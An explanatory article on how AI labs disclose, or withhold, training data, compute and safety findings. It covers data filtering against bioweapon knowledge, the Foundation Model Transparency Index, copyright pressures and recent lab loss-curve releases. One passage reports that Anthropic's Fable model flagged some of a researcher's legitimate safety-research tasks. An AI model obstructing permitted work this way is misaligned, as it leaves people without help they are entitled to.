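Anthropic seems to have become less enthusiastic about filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, later wrote on X that it wasn't the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic removed only very specific information, capabilities hardly fell. Removing enough to lower them would probably take out so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools, which agrees with EleutherAI's finding about supplied documents.

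One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* replied on LessWrong, asking how elaborate Anthropic's filter was and how much ordinary biology knowledge the models lost. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed texts with harmless biology texts, which had repaired most of the damage in the EleutherAI experiment, and whether it had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's post contains no answers to these questions. Wei may well be right, but an outside developer deciding whether to filter can't tell if Anthropic found a limit of the technique or only of its own version.

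Here secrecy gets in the way of safety work. If Anthropic published the answers, other developers would learn how to build a better filter or when filtering isn't worthwhile, while an attacker would learn at most which kinds of text to add back. Labs can publish such findings without releasing a model. Anthropic has since described a way of confining dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) to a removable part of a model's weights, and called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Public research has also continued, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows that removing individual tokens from training data can change a model's capabilities cheaply and at scale, even when the labels that guide the filter are imperfect.

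O’Brien and colleagues have also become less confident in the filtering method they tested in *Deep Ignorance*. They presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 with a call for several layers of defence. That autumn, joint lead author Kyle O’Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he had played down the danger of a model that could look things up, because a person could use the same search engine. A year later, AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock were helping him enormously, even though he already knew how to code. He worried that companies releasing open weights were treating filtering as a solution. Publishing the method let him and others find its limits, but it may also have encouraged developers to rely on it too much.

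### Could outsiders get access without publication?

Sutskever acknowledged "merit" in the idea that outsiders help to develop safeguards. "If more people would study those models, we would learn more about them", he told Vincent, and he said OpenAI had given certain academic and research institutions access for that reason. The Alignment Research Center's early tests of GPT-4 are an example. Such limited access is a good compromise because testers can look for dangerous behaviour without the company giving its weights to criminals or its methods to rivals.

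But the company chooses the testers and can dismiss them. Biderman gave the Senate the example of Baldur, a model for formal reasoning that Google and several academics built on top of Minerva, Google's mathematics model. When the project ended, the academics lost access to the model. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details. But she told The Verge that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions, and she wanted independent third parties to have a larger role. The access rules that Biderman wanted from regulators in 2024 would also be a form of controlled access, but she objects to leaving the company in control of it.

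Safety researchers with ordinary customer access can face obstacles too. O'Brien found in 2026 that Anthropic's Fable model was flagging some tasks in his safety research, especially analysis of how efficiently his training runs used their chips. He could use a weaker model instead, but he didn't yet know how much this would slow him down.

*Deep Ignorance* required training one model with the dangerous text and another without it, so even full access to a finished model would not have been enough. A LessWrong commenter estimated that a training run of about that size costs $20,000, which a small institute can afford. Only the largest companies can afford the same comparison on a frontier model, so outside researchers would need one of them to run it and let them inspect the data, the filter and the results.

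Biderman is fairly optimistic about wide access to AI in computer security, though she doesn't argue that it is safe in every field. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in August 2026, she said she saw no reason to believe it would favour attackers over defenders in the long run, and that giving defenders these tools improves security on average. Defenders can use a model to find and repair a software flaw much faster than they can protect the human body against a new pathogen, so the argument doesn't apply to the weapons that *Deep Ignorance* was about.

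She also said on the podcast that the way to a safer world is to make AIs less agentic, or less able to pursue tasks on their own. If the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, she didn't think people should be developing frontier models, "just full stop". That goes further than the secrecy Sutskever defended, which at best slows down other companies while OpenAI keeps building. She is therefore arguing only that people outside the companies need to be able to study the dangers as long as the companies build these models, not that openness is the safest possible policy.

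## What would adequate disclosure look like, and why do labs not provide it?

For Biderman, adequate disclosure means giving outsiders the training data itself. In September 2023 she counted only three organisations that had released a language model with its full data. In her Senate statement she also asked for the evaluation code and experimental setup. EleutherAI's Pythia models meet this standard.

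The count is now out of date. In December 2024 the French company Pleias released models of up to 3 billion parameters. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, reported that they were trained only on text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published Olmo 3 with all its training data and full details of how it was trained. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, noted that scientists can try a method on several snapshots of such a model, or trace an answer to particular documents. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3, and none of the companies with the strongest models has published as much.

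### What the Transparency Index rewards

In October 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models tried to grade companies with its Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data work. Of these indicators, 32 concerned the resources behind a model, including data, labour and compute, 33 concerned the model itself and its risks, and 35 concerned its distribution and use.

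Biderman thought the index measured the wrong thing. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), which she wrote with Lambert, SE Gyges and Aviya Skowron and which EleutherAI also published on its blog, argues that the Stanford team was actually grading how well companies document commercial products. The index's weighting supports this. A company that disclosed nothing about its resources could still score 68, while a research project that documented its data, training and model perfectly but had no product or users to report on could score at most 65.

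In Stanford CRFM's May 2024 assessment, GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics". The critics would have given it zero. The assessors awarded one point for disclosing all the stages of training, because OpenAI's system card mentions pretraining, RLHF and some further steering of the model. They awarded another because the card gives some account of what the stages are for. Most chatbot developers were using roughly the same stages by then, so a scientist who wanted to reproduce GPT-4 would learn almost nothing from this. Still, zero seems too harsh, since the researchers who misunderstood text-davinci-002 in 2022 lacked this kind of information.

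The indicators on labour fit research projects badly. The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an openly released model from BigScience, an international research collaboration. A small group of named people had done its data work, so publishing their wages would have meant publishing individual salaries, and BLOOM-Z did not get the wage point. GPT-4 did not get it either, but in the 2024 assessment it got a point for labour protections because of a footnote in which OpenAI says that its annotators receive a market wage and can refuse unpleasant tasks. Outsiders cannot check that claim. The 2024 scoring notes allow the wage point to a developer that reports paying nobody, which helps projects run by volunteers but not those with a few named employees.

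BLOOM-Z also lost points for not disclosing which users and behaviours are prohibited, although its licence covers this. The critics counted at least seven points wrongly lost over licensing. Other indicators concerned the market sectors in which people use the model, but Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM-Z, can't know what people do with a downloaded model without spying on them.

Biderman and her co-authors compared writing about a model's possible harms to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. The comparison works for general discussions of risk, but it is less fair to a system card that reports how often a particular model gave dangerous answers, because customers would not otherwise have that information about the product.

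They also expected companies to game the index. A large company could hire people to write a document for every indicator, which a small research group can't afford, and the company could reach 82 points just by copying what at least one other company already did. Their own rescoring gave BLOOM-Z 87 points, while the highest score in the original index was 54. All four acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that did, so the 87 is not an independent measurement. They conceded that openly released models had scored higher than closed ones even under the Stanford scoring.

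According to Lambert, Shayne Longpre, one of the index's creators, privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. Public changes came later, when the team kept the 100 indicators for the 2024 edition but asked companies to submit their own reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) then rewrote the indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The new indicators include whether a developer describes its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and whether it reports how much the training data overlaps with the tests. Both are close to what Biderman wants. Wan and colleagues kept an indicator on detecting machine-generated content, although the critics had said nobody could do this reliably for text. They attribute the changes to new research, changes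 in the industry and their own experience, and don't credit the critique.

### Copyright as a reason for silence

In her Senate statement, Biderman attributed the secrecy about data to legal risk, writing that "Openness is a liability". She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that would love to be more open but didn't dare while the law was unclear. A company that publishes its training data gives copyright holders a list of what it copied. Otherwise, they have to suspect the copying first and then get the evidence through a court.

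Meta's experience fits her account. In February 2023 Meta disclosed that it had trained LLaMA partly on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that was part of EleutherAI's own Pile. In July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing that disclosure. Less than two weeks later Meta released Llama 2 and described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the suit, so the suit may not have caused the change, but other companies could see that the plaintiffs had used the earlier disclosure against Meta.

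Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

EleutherAI has tried to show that developers can avoid the problem. In June 2025 it and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, which did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of that size. When the dataset came out, Biderman said that copyright suits had hardly changed where companies get their data but had made them much less open about it. She added that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits were the reason they hadn't published their work on data. This is second-hand evidence from people she didn't name, though they were in a position to know. The Common Pile models don't establish whether there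 is enough openly licensed text to train a frontier model.

Biderman's remedy, and the main point of her statement to the senators, was clear US rules on copyright and AI training. She asked that any such rules recognise that researchers, auditors and the public need access to training data, as do the companies that sell models.

Legal clarity would help a developer whose conduct turned out to be legal, but it might do little for the others. The judge in the Bartz case ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That fairly clear ruling gives a company with pirated books more reason to keep quiet about them. To get such a company to disclose its data, lawmakers would probably have to require disclosure or protect companies that come forward.

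### Competition as a reason for silence

Fear of copyright lawsuits can't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, because disclosing those figures wouldn't give anyone grounds to sue. OpenAI's stated reason, competition, applies to these details as well as to the training data.

Competition can also be a reason to release a model. Willison (2026) reproduced an email, made public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, that Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Altman wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought such releases discouraged others from releasing similarly powerful models and made it "harder for new efforts to get funded". One email doesn't establish the motive for everything OpenAI did later, but it undermines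 the idea that the company was open for the sake of science until competition forced it to stop.

Companies that release open weights offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. Anyone who downloads a model can read off its architecture and size, so those are no longer worth hiding. Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, said of its open-weights model Inkling that it has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for any one token, and that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The rule of thumb for training compute, applied to the parameters in use, gives

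6 × (41 × 10⁹ parameters) × (45 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

or about 35 times as much as GPT-3. But Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American lab, and the document on training data even shorter.

One would expect this if companies feared copyright suits, or if they regarded the data as a trade secret, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 in the 2025 index complicates both explanations, because IBM operates under the same American law and also has competitors. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers. Business customers probably ask where the data came from before they take on the legal risk, which gives sellers a reason to disclose it.

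In February 2025, Biderman also accused OpenAI of enforcing secrecy by sending legal threats over leaked details of GPT-4. No letter, recipient or second account has become public to support her allegation, nor has any reply from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Threatens Popular GitHub Project With Lawsuit Over API Use* describes a different dispute, about a programmer whose software accessed OpenAI's models through other websites without paying, so it does not corroborate her allegation.

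### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some of the fall may reflect the new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to report. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models.

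The companies' documents from 2025 are similar to the GPT-4 report. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI lists the kinds of data it used: public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic gives a cut-off date for the web data and says its crawler follows websites' instructions and stays out of password-protected pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 report names the type of Transformer and the chips, but not the number of parameters. None of the three documents gives the amount of text used for training or how much came from each source.

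European law now requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's template asks for the amount of data in broad bands, the main public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top tenth of domains by volume. The summary could show an author that a company had scraped a large e-book site, but not whether it had taken her book. Companies must also keep a technical file on the architecture, number of parameters and training compute, which regulators, but not the public, can demand. Regulators' access partly meets Biderman's objection to audits by outsiders the company approves, because a company can't choose its regulator, but it doesn't help a scientist who wants to run an experiment.

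| | Architecture and size | Training data | Compute | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4 system cards | No | Kinds of source | No | Outline |
| Gemini 2.5 report | Type of design, no size | Kinds of source | Type of chip, no total | Outline |
| EU public summary | No | Broad size band, main sources | No | No |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | In full | Yes | Yes |

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Labs normally keep these figures private. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of four means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining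 loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had cited safety as a reason for secrecy.

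The figures supply none of the items Biderman asks for. They measure the result of pretraining, but a reader can't infer the data, model size or method from them. They aren't entirely new either, since the GPT-4 report charted that model's loss on OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a worry that OpenAI might not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the sudden acceleration was an artefact of measurement. Outsiders could settle these doubts if they had the test text and the models, but OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed.

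Anthropic responded to OpenAI's article on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the article a valuable contribution and wrote, "Labs rarely share this kind of data". Kaplan objected to using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, partly because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Both companies were discussing how to slow the race between them, not responding to Biderman.

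A month earlier, Anthropic had been more guarded with an outside evaluator. METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was at least allowed to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

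Mowshowitz reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode suspected, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures. If so, Anthropic decided within a month that it could publish them, once OpenAI had gone first. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The three measurements would help the public judge how fast the company is moving, but they do not cover what its models were trained on.
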